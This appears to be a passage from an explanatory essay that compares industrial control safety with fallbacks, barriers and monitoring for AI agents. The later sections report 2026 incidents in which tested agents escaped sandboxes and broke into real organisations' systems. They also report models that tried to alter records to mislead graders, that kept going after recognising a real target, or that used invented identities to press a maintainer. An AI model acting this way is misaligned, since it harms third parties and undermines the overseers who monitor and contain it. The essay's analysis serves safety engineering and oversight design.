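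A similar check applied to Luo's cooling controller, which was not a language model. The building management system tested each proposed action for safety and could change it before passing it to the equipment. The available actions also varied with the weather. In cold weather, some chiller plants can switch off their compressors and cool the water passively, and the software then ignored the settings that no longer applied. A predefined list of actions can therefore vary with conditions, as long as somebody has planned for them. For example, a shop could withdraw its agent's power to give refunds whenever the fraud-detection service is down.

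How much a fixed list limits a model's usefulness depends on the job. Rosenthal's model can't start a spare pump or ask a technician to look at a noisy valve. When the job is only to hold a known target, a language model may add little anyway, since MPC alone did this better in Rosenthal's tests.

A company can use its own records to estimate how much an agent could do with a fixed list of operations. It could take 1,000 past customer requests and count how many an agent could have handled with ten operations, such as looking up an order, changing a delivery date or refunding up to $50. If the count is 850, the other 150 would still go to people. The agent could take fewer kinds of action, but it would still understand customers who write in any language and describe their problem in any order. For many office jobs, that understanding is most of a language model's value, so a fixed list is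 probably a good trade-off.

A short list of permitted operations is a bad way to limit a coding agent. The agent has to write new code, and a list of ten fixed operations would exclude most of that work. If even one operation let the agent run any program it wrote, it could again take every action the list was meant to exclude. Companies that want coding agents therefore have to rely mainly on restricting where the agents' programs run and what those programs can reach.

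## What takes over when the agent is stopped?

Limiting an agent's actions reduces the damage it can do before somebody stops it. Something else then has to take over the agent's work, or at least leave it in a safe condition. In a process plant, engineers have usually decided how this will happen before they switch on a new controller.

### Switching off a plant controller

Switching off an MPC usually changes very little, because the DCS loops underneath keep running. Each loop holds the last setpoint it received or a default that engineers chose. If the MPC last set one tray's target to 78°C, the temperature loop keeps adjusting the steam to hold it there. The column may waste some energy, but it stays under control, and the operators have run it that way before.

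Where engineers let the MPC move a valve directly, however, no loop is running underneath, so the fallback has to start one. Darby and colleagues add that MPCs commonly switch themselves off when they can't find a way to balance the flows into and out of a tank. The operator may then take over a tank that is already filling. Fallbacks also differ in how much they can do. Google's older rules could run the cooling automatically, but ENEOS had only its operators to fall back on.

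### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a formal design that pairs a controller nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers trust. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with two sorting programs. Programmers have proved that the slow one always works, but they can't prove this for the fast one. The fast program runs first, with a time limit, and can only rearrange the items in the list, not add, delete or change them. If it finishes in time, a simple check goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the fast program is late or gets the order wrong, the slow program takes over, so the user always gets a correctly sorted list.

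A control command is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular steam flow is correct. Sha proposes checking the state the command would leave the plant in. If the simple controller could still keep the plant safe from that state, the command is carried out, even if it is a poor one.

Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, describe three programs that run in this order in every control cycle:

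1. The safety controller, which is simple and verified, computes a command and places it in the output buffer.
2. The complex controller, which performs better but may contain errors, computes its own command.
3. The decision module works out whether the plant would stay safe under the complex controller's command. If so, it replaces the command in the buffer.

If the complex controller crashes or runs late, the safe command is already in place, so nobody has to notice the failure and start the fallback.

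Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with the aircraft. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle. A trusted fallback therefore restricts the advanced controller even when nothing goes wrong.

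### Why the safety limit is too late

A state is admissible if it breaks no safety condition. It is recoverable if the safety controller would keep every later state admissible after taking over from there. Some admissible states aren't recoverable, because the plant takes time to respond.

Suppose a tank overflows at 100 cm and its level can rise by at most 2 cm a minute. The safety controller responds to trouble by closing the inlet valve, which slows the rise by 0.2 cm a minute every minute. If the level is $h$ and is rising at rate $r$, it will climb another $r^2/(2 \times 0.2)$ before it stops. The recoverable states are therefore those with

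$$h + 2.5\,r^2 \le 100.$$

If the level is at 95 cm and rising by 1 cm a minute, it will peak at 97.5 cm, so the state is recoverable. If it is rising by 2 cm a minute instead, the tank will overflow, because the level would have to reach 105 cm before it stopped rising. This is true even though the level hasn't yet exceeded any limit. A monitor that switched only at 100 cm would do so about five minutes too late to prevent the overflow.

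Abdi and colleagues describe a rule for switching to the safety controller in time. At each check, the decision module calculates what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If that would break a limit at any point, the module switches immediately. Suppose it checks the tank once a minute, and the level is 87 cm and rising at full speed. One more minute would take the level to 89 cm, and it would then peak at 99 cm, so the complex controller may continue. At the next check the level is 89 cm, and one more minute would take it to 91 cm and the peak to 101 cm. The module therefore switches, and the level peaks at 99 cm.

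*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common shortcut of shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long each interval lasts. Here the margin would be 2 cm.

This all depends on knowing the process. If the valve has begun to stick and takes 15 minutes to close instead of 10, the level climbs 15 cm after the switch, and switching at 89 cm is too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching is limited by how well engineers have characterised the recoverable region. The definition also doesn't require a quick recovery. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) points out that existing designs for backup controllers set no real-time deadline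 for correcting an unsafe course.

### Three conditions for a fallback

The plant examples suggest three conditions that a fallback for an AI agent should also meet.

First, the fallback must be able to do the work that can't wait. It can be slower or more expensive than the agent.

Second, the backup must already be ready to take over, with the access and information it needs. The agent must also be unable to interfere with it. Sha requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, and an agent with permission to edit its own backup script would break this rule.

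Third, the fallback must be able to recover from the current state. Some fallbacks can recover from states that others cannot. For example, an engineer may be able to finish a half-done database change that a script could not.

In principle, the rule about one more interval also applies to agents. A company would let an agent take its next action only if the fallback would still work afterwards. In the tank, one more minute uses up at most 2 cm of the margin. An agent can use up the whole margin with one command, as the agent at PocketOS did, so the company has to check before each action that could do this.

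### Halting partway through a task

The simplest response is to stop the agent and replace it with nothing. This is safe if the agent only reads and drafts, or if it is between tasks.

Suppose instead that an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each one from the old database as it goes. Someone stops it after 6,000. The website still looks up customers in the old database, so those 6,000 customers can't log in. The company would have been better off if the agent had finished or had never started.

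A negotiation has the same problem, with another party involved. An agent offers a supplier $40,000 for a machine, open until Friday, and intends to cancel an order elsewhere if the supplier accepts. Someone halts the agent on Wednesday, and the supplier accepts on Thursday. The company may now have bought two machines. To make the halt safe, a person would have had to find the open offer and withdraw it.

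Stopping an agent can also leave behind changes that nobody knows about. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent gave the name "Alex Turner" to the administrator account it was using, sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the account still renamed. Stopping the agent sooner would have saved time but would not have restored the account's original name.

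Halting is still the right first move when an agent is doing harm. Developers can make halting safer by planning the task around points where the agent can stop. In the database example, the agent could copy all the records, leave the old database in use, and let an engineer check the copy before the website switches over. Customers would then notice nothing if someone stopped the agent before the switch.

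### Handing over to a person

People can deal with situations that no script covers, so they are often the best fallback for an unusual task. A plant operator has the same instrument readings as the MPC and has been watching it throughout the shift. But a person called in to replace an agent may find several hundred commands in a log and an unfinished plan. To take over quickly, that person needs a current list of what the agent has changed, what it has promised and what is still waiting for a reply.

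The person also needs enough time. Suppose an insurer's agent decides 1,000 claims a day, and the insurer has kept two clerks who can each decide 50 a day. If the agent is off for three days, the backlog grows by 2,700 claims. This may be acceptable if only 80 claims a day are urgent and a simple rule can pick them out, because the clerks can then decide those first instead of leaving them to wait with the others.

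This fallback decays even if nobody decides to remove it. A year later, one clerk has left, and the other hasn't decided a claim alone for months. Scripts decay too, as passwords expire and the databases they use change. The insurer is unlikely to notice any of this while the agent works well. A plant's base-layer loops are partly protected from such neglect because they run every day underneath the MPC, and a failed loop shows up as poor control.

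The surest remedy is to keep using the fallback. In the cooling-plant trials, running the old controller every other day also showed that it still worked. The insurer could send 5% of its claims to the clerks, but those 50 claims a day would take all of one clerk's time. Dismissing both clerks would save more money, but then the insurer would have to hire and train people during an outage.

### Passing the work to an older or weaker model

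A company can also replace the agent with an earlier version, which is quick and makes sense if an update has caused a new fault. But the older model has not been verified the way Sha's slow sorting program has. It only has a longer record than the new model, and that record is usually much shorter than the 747's 25 years. It may also share the new model's weaknesses, and an outage can stop both if they run on the same supplier's computers.

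A fallback model can also take over single requests. If a classifier flags a request as possibly dangerous, for example because it seems to involve breaking into a computer, the software can pass it to a less capable model. This is often better than refusing outright, because a user whose innocent request was flagged by mistake still gets an answer. A malicious user gets less help than the original model would have given.

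However, this kind of routing mainly limits what the system can do, and doesn't address what the first model has already done. Suppose an agent is on step 25 of a 40-step database change when the classifier flags a command. The weaker model takes over a half-changed database and a plan that may be too difficult for it. If a planted instruction in an email misled the first model, the second may read the same email and obey it too. A developer who switches models mid-task still needs a way to finish the task or back out of it.

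### Restoring a saved state

Many agent frameworks, the software in which developers build and run agents, can save a checkpoint of the agent's progress and return to it later. This looks like the restart that Abdi and colleagues designed for embedded controllers, in which the computer reloads all its software and reruns any unfinished tasks. But they assume that repeating a completed task does no harm. That is reasonable for a valve, since setting it to 50% twice has the same effect as setting it once, but repeating an invoice payment sends the money twice.

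In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulated outside services to test what happens when software restores an agent to a point just before an irreversible action. The agent repeated the action in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. A service that rejects exact duplicates may not catch the repeat, because a language model can word the request differently the second time. The researchers also found reports of problems with repeated or leftover side effects in 12 agent frameworks.

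A restored agent may repeat its mistake. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. In 31% of runs, something had flagged a deviation, but no response removed its effects. A language model classified these failures, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the general finding is plausible because restoring a saved plan also restores its faults.

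*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, distinguishes restoring an agent's memory, backing out of a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any of these, and the last is the rarest.

Some outside effects can't be undone. The recipient of a wrong email may act on it before a correction arrives. A refund is a second payment, which may need the recipient's cooperation and may arrive after a rent payment has bounced. If the agent reveals a password, the company can change it so that the old one is useless, but it has no similar remedy if the agent reveals a patient's diagnosis.

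### Compensating actions

Database engineers have long faced a milder version of this problem. One of their solutions, the saga pattern, breaks a long transaction into short steps and pairs each with a compensating action, such as cancelling a flight that the step booked. If a later step fails, software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) built this into the software around an agent. RAC records every tool call. When a call fails, RAC first retries it, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If neither works, it reverses the completed calls. RAC reports these steps to the agent, so the agent doesn't have to work out the recovery itself.

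In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The agent then had to cancel the first two. RAC did this in 2 of 3 runs. SagaLLM, an earlier system that uses a language model to plan the steps and their compensations in advance, did it in 1. Two ordinary agents always failed. With a more advanced model, GPT-5.4, all four systems failed every time. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they suggest that a better model won't necessarily be better at cleaning up. In another test, without the usual caps on its effort, SagaLLM kept replanning and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations.

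RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. This is unsafe because it classes irreversible actions, such as sending an email, as harmless. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a safer default, in which the company classifies actions in advance and must explicitly authorise any that it can't compensate. The paper also notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with others. For example, if one agent adds 20 units to the stock count by mistake and another sells them, correcting the count doesn't cancel the sales.

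Another approach is to delay the irreversible step. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that reserves a flight, hotel and car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, though perhaps for a fee. It holds the email until all the actions are ready to become final. If the flight reservation fails, it cancels the others and discards the email.

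Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 simulated shop tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. It completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other residue, while most of the alternatives managed 0–7%. But a method that restored checkpoints and replayed the task did about as well, at 53%. Atomix showed a clearer advantage in a separate test with emails, where it blocked all 500 that should not have gone out and released all 500 valid ones. That required someone to have correctly labelled email as irreversible. Delaying an action also doesn't work when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. In a negotiation, for example, each offer has to reach the other side before the agent can decide on the next one.

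### When the confirmation gets lost

Recovery is particularly difficult when the agent doesn't know whether its last action worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks with and without a fault. In the main experiment, the outside service made the requested change, but its confirmation never reached the agent. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. Among the tasks they could complete normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Agents that tried again duplicated the action in 53% of all trials.

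One remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. This makes a payment behave more like a setpoint, which a controller can send twice without harm. With keys, recovery rose from 40% to 100% for a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. But only 3 of the 12 services in the test recognised the keys, so the average gain was about 11 percentage points and could have been due to chance. A private log kept by the agent's software helped very little, because it recorded that the agent had sent a request but not whether the service had carried it out.

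The timing of the fault also mattered. When the fault came before the change, none of the recovery methods caused duplicates in tasks the agent could normally do. But simple retries, keys for single calls and private logs all failed when it came partway through a change with several parts. A company that stops an agent at an arbitrary moment risks interrupting it partway through such a change.

The main experiment used two small open models, so the percentages probably don't describe the best agents of 2026, but Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between normal work and recovery in commercial models. An agent's record on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence that the company can stop it safely, and the company should test interruptions separately.

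### Where an agent can have an adequate fallback

The case for agent fallbacks is strongest in narrow jobs where software can check the result before it affects anyone. Suppose an agent plans a courier company's delivery routes each evening. A simple program checks that every parcel appears exactly once and that no driver exceeds the legal hours. If the agent hasn't produced a valid plan by 10 pm, an older program assigns parcels by postcode.

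This meets all three conditions. The postcode program does the essential job, and the company can run it every night to confirm that it works. The state is recoverable because no van leaves before the check. However badly the agent performs, the parcels go out on routes that pass the check, though those routes may be inefficient. As with Sha's sorting program, the guarantee covers only what the check tests, so the agent could still send a heavy lorry over a weak bridge.

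STRATUS, a group of agents that detects, diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud services, can undo its own repairs. Kang and colleagues explain that it makes each repair as a limited transaction and keeps a stack of the actions taken. If a measure of severity shows that the repair has failed, an undo agent reverses those actions. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. Undoing a repair returns the service to its earlier state, with the original fault still present, so it works as a fallback only if engineers are available to fix that fault.

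The survey also covers agents in daily use, such as XiHe, which assisted with over 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time needed to find a cause by 25.8%. The companies that built these agents reported the results themselves. If an agent that only helps with diagnosis stops, engineers go back to finding causes more slowly without it, and there is nothing to undo. Whether or not the reported figures are accurate, this fallback requires keeping the engineers.

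Many office jobs could come close to this standard if the company splits them into small, separate cases. When someone stops a refund agent, at most one refund should be in progress, and staff should be able to check with the payment service whether it went through. The other customers can wait for a person or use the old web form.

A general agent is harder to replace because a company may have bought it for work that nobody could do before. The company then has no old script or experienced operator to return to, and has to ask how long the work can wait. A search for new battery materials can stop for a month without hurting anyone, so halting the agent is enough. If the agent orders a hospital's medicines, the hospital needs a replacement before its stock runs out.

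## What replaces the plant's physical limits and interlocks?

A fallback can take over only after a person or program detects that the controller is misbehaving. Until then, a plant relies on its interlocks and the physical limits of its equipment, which work whatever the controller does. An AI agent acts mostly through software, which has few such limits. In 2026, agents built on two companies' models got into other organisations' systems during tests.

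### What the equipment does by itself

Suppose a controller commands the steam valve on a heated tank to open fully and stay open. The valve can pass at most perhaps 10 tonnes of steam an hour, and repeating the command doesn't increase that. That steam carries a known amount of heat. The tank also can't fill faster than its feed pump delivers liquid, so engineers can work out the soonest it could overflow.

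Many dangers also take time to develop. If $Q$ is the surplus heat going into the tank, $m$ is the mass of liquid and $c$ is the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, the temperature rises at the rate

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{Q}{mc}.$$

If 20 tonnes of liquid has a specific heat of 2.5 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, 500 kilowatts of surplus heat raises its temperature by 0.6°C a minute. If the danger begins 30°C above the normal temperature, the operators have 50 minutes to act. A bad controller can't shorten that time unless the valve can deliver more heat.

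Engineers can build more margin into the equipment. If they fit a smaller steam valve on a distillation column, the column can't produce more vapour than the condenser can handle, even if the controller holds the valve fully open. They also fit relief valves. In the common type, a spring holds the valve shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open. It needs no software or electricity, and engineers size it for a bad case, such as full steam with no cooling water.

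Physical limits don't always prevent harm, though. Some reactions give off heat and speed up as they get hotter, so the temperature can run away within minutes. A relief valve can also stick. Plants with hazards like these depend more on interlocks.

### Why interlocks have their own hardware

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires the ordinary control system to be separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety functions. If a tank's level sensor sticks at 60%, the controller keeps filling the tank because the reading never rises. An interlock that used the same sensor would not stop the flow, but one with its own sensor, logic and shut-off valve would. The controller should also be unable to change the level at which the interlock acts.

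Under the standard, a company can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a protection that runs inside the ordinary control system, however good the programming is. To claim more, it has to build the protection as a safety instrumented system.

Governments want a similar separation when plants adopt AI. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. They want people to remain responsible for safety and the process to keep running safely if the AI fails. They also prefer that a plant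 send data out to an AI system rather than give it standing access to the control network. A controller like ENEOS's is compatible with the advice on safety functions, because the plant's interlocks stayed active whatever the AI did.

An interlock can be reachable even when it runs on separate hardware. The security company FireEye reported in December 2017 that human attackers had got into the safety controllers of an industrial plant. The controllers detected a fault and shut the process down. Plant engineers have since had to consider intelligent opponents as well as broken parts.

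### The arithmetic of independent barriers

Engineers use a calculation called layer of protection analysis to decide whether a plant has enough barriers. Suppose a cooling valve sticks once in ten years. The first barrier is an operator who responds to an alarm, and this fails 1 time in 10. The second is an interlock that fails 1 time in 100. The expected number of accidents per year is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

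or one in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases, one cause disables both barriers. The alarm and the interlock might share a power supply, or a technician might have set both sensors wrongly on the same afternoon. In the other 95% of cases, the barriers fail independently at the old rates. The result is

$$0.1 \times \left[0.05 + 0.95 \times (0.1 \times 0.01)\right] \approx 0.0051,$$

or one accident in about 196 years. The shared cause has made accidents about fifty times as frequent.

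Buying a better interlock hardly helps. Even if it failed only 1 time in 1,000, there would still be an accident about every 200 years. With the original interlock, the engineers would have to reduce the shared cause from 5% of cases to 0.1% to get back to even one accident in 5,000 years. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the right answer only if the barriers fail independently, and the same is true when one agent checks another.

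Agents can also test barriers much more often. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a day, and in one task in 10,000 it tries something harmful that only the barriers can stop. That is about 36 attempts a year, compared with once in ten years for the valve. The two independent barriers would let through one attempt about every 27 years. With the 5% shared cause, they would let through nearly two a year.

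### The barriers around an agent

Developers have several barriers available, and they differ in how easily an agent could affect them.

| Barrier | Who or what enforces it | How an agent could get at it |
|---|---|---|
| A computer with no network connection | Missing cables and radio links | Through people who carry its output elsewhere |
| A sandbox on a connected computer | Software on the same machine | Through a flaw in that software |
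| A firewall on separate equipment | The network's administrators | Through a flaw, or through a permitted service that leads further |
| A short-lived credential | The service that issued it | By renewing it or finding another |
| An AI monitor | The company's software | Through the text it writes, which the monitor reads |
| A spending cap at a bank | The bank | By using a login that can change the cap |

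The disconnected computer comes closest to a physical limit, and a prepaid card is fairly close. If the card holds $500 and has no overdraft, the agent can't spend more than $500 with it, much as a pump can't deliver more liquid than its supply tank holds. A budget in the agent's own settings file is much weaker, because the agent may be able to edit the file. The bank's cap is independent of the agent, but it protects only the money in that account.

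A sandbox and a firewall count as two barriers only if no single stolen password or software flaw can defeat both. OpenAI now requires two layers of network isolation for its riskier research work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster. It has also added controls to stop the programs inside from changing their own network boundaries. These measures follow the same reasoning as IEC 61511, although both layers are still software.

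Monitors also need some independence from the agents they watch. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to mislead automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the records that its graders and monitors read. A monitor would have been much less useful if the only log had been a file the agent could edit.

An agent's training and instructions also reduce the chance that it will do harm, but a company shouldn't count them as a separate barrier against the agent. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to attack an outside company because it recognised that the attack wasn't part of its task, but it carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead.

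### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet.

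The agents were looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that serve datasets on Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and limited internal data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

Several warnings came before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity brought down a shared internal service. OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and the break-in took place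 from 11 to 13 July.

Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the activity on its systems. OpenAI learned of its part in the incident only after another alert on 19 July. It stopped the test, shut down the family of internal models that had done most of the damage, and locked away their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It later paused some training. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. When a severe alert reaches staff, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

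OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved the system after studying the incident, so this claim is little evidence of how quickly the system would detect something unfamiliar. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July. The missed warnings in May and June fell outside that period.

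### Three other disclosures

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. The tests belonged to an outside partner, and a misconfiguration had left the models with internet access, although Anthropic's instructions told them they had none.

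The most serious case involved a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and notified its partner and the three organisations four days later. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic has promised to monitor its tests more closely and to check the companies that supply them more strictly. We can't calculate a failure rate from the six runs, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection.

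The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a security test with seven models in late July. AISI had deliberately left internet access open. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, spread over nine of its 43 runs by the published counts. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

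AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped every run within an hour and informed the people and organisations affected. AISI now requires a specific justification before giving a test internet access, and it is introducing monitors that can block actions during a test.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent had a more ordinary task, looking up public spending on medicines. During this internal test in June, it gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. The agent saw unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI told ITPro that its models "took actions we did not intend". OpenAI also said it found no evidence of access to patient records, according to its statement in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI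 agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI found the activity in August and notified Australia on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security problems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later and called the delay unacceptable. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since apologised and is setting up an Australian task force. Albanese's government plans to make AI companies report such incidents and to create a regulator that can impose penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

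Neither Australia's systems nor the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected the intrusion. A developer therefore can't count on outsiders' security as one of its barriers, even though Hugging Face's team and the software maintainer did stop the agents they faced.

### Does an agent look for the gaps?

A column controller chooses from a short list of numbers, none of which changes the interlock. It may still find a loophole within that list, as the cooling controller did when two thermometers disagreed, but engineers can study the whole list in advance. An agent with a shell can try actions that nobody has listed, and some of them may affect the barriers meant to contain the agent.

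This makes calculations based on barrier failure rates less reliable. An interlock's 1-in-100 failure rate comes from how often its parts break down, and a valve is no more likely to stick when the interlock is broken. An agent, however, can wait for a barrier to fail or keep trying to get past it. If it makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, it has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Its chances may be higher, because it can learn from failed attempts.

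Agents can also help one another. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but they left each other messages on a shared service, so many agents could use what one discovered. In AISI's tests, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. These count as shared causes in the calculation. Copies of a column controller would not pass on a fault in this way.

The evidence doesn't show that capable agents always behave like this. AISI found nothing of the kind in 112 of its 122 runs, and some of OpenAI's agents read the messages and refused to take part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was rather cautious, according to Fortune (2026). Task difficulty seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved,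 and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages during the incident were among those 198. An agent that got credit for reporting "this can't be done" would have less reason to look elsewhere. OpenAI is now training its models to stop in such cases.

### The case that these were configuration failures

Anthropic thinks its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how far their aims match what their developers intend). The models were told to capture a hidden piece of information and were wrongly told that they had no internet access. They used basic techniques, and nobody had properly checked the connection. AISI likewise says that it chose to give its agents open internet access, that they did not try to escape the sandbox, and that some tasks were misconfigured in a way that would lead an agent to conclude wrongly that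 no permitted solution existed.

OpenAI's figures also give this reading some support. When OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents run with, the tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold. It calls these experiments preliminary, but they suggest the test conditions mattered a lot.

A process engineer would recognise this mistake. IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep running with a safety device bypassed only if the company has analysed the hazard and put adequate substitutes in place. The developers had good reasons to switch off safeguards, since they wanted to measure what the models could do, but they then needed stronger isolation and live monitoring to replace them.

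Plants also test their interlocks regularly, because a broken interlock can go unnoticed until somebody needs it. If it breaks at an average rate of $\lambda$ times a year and engineers test and repair it every $T$ years, the chance that it is broken at a random moment is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

An interlock that breaks once in 50 years and is tested every year is unavailable about 1% of the time. Software settings change far more often. Suppose a change opens a hole in a sandbox once a year on average. If engineers check every three months, the sandbox has a hole about 12% of the time. If a program checks every day, the figure drops to about 0.14%. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and nobody noticed it until July. A simple daily attempt to reach the internet from inside the test environment would have taken very little effort.

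### Where that explanation falls short

Configuration explains Anthropic's cases best and OpenAI's worst. OpenAI had designed and tested its sandbox to keep the agents off the internet, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. A daily check would have confirmed only that the known routes were closed. OpenAI closed one set of routes in early July, and the agents found another within days.

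In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system and continued each time. Mythos 5 considered that publishing its package might be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. But a newer internal model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Some of AISI's agents went outside their task even though they already had what they needed to solve it properly.

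Each organisation has a stake in how its own incident is explained. Anthropic can fix a configuration failure more easily than a flaw in its models' behaviour, and OpenAI looks less careless if its agents exploited unknown flaws than if its staff ignored warnings. Most of the evidence comes from agents instructed to break into something, so it is of little use for judging an agent that handles invoices. The Medicare case is more relevant to ordinary work because the agent only had to look up statistics, but OpenAI has published much less about it.

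### What the two readings ask of a staged rollout

If these were mainly configuration failures, a company can keep the plant's sequence of stages and add the condition that the barriers pass a test before the agent is promoted. Before each stage, an engineer would confirm that the agent cannot reach forbidden systems, that its credentials expire on time and that the bank refuses a payment above the cap. Automated versions would run every day. As long as the tests passed, the company could treat the barriers as fixed and judge the agent on its record.

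If capable agents sometimes search for gaps, a barrier that stopped one model may not stop the next, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. A company would therefore have to retest its barriers whenever it changes the model, and the testers should include both people and strong AI systems trying to get out. It would also need at least one outer barrier that the agent cannot reach, such as a missing network connection or an account with little money in it.

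The second reading also suggests that an agent may need stronger isolation during testing than it will later in ordinary use. The first stage of a controller's rollout is normally the safest because the simulator has no connection to the plant's valves, and the plant needs more protection as engineers extend the controller's authority. But all four of these incidents happened during tests, before anyone had given the agents a job. An agent in a sandbox may be more capable than any its developer has released, have fewer safeguards, and face a task it cannot solve.
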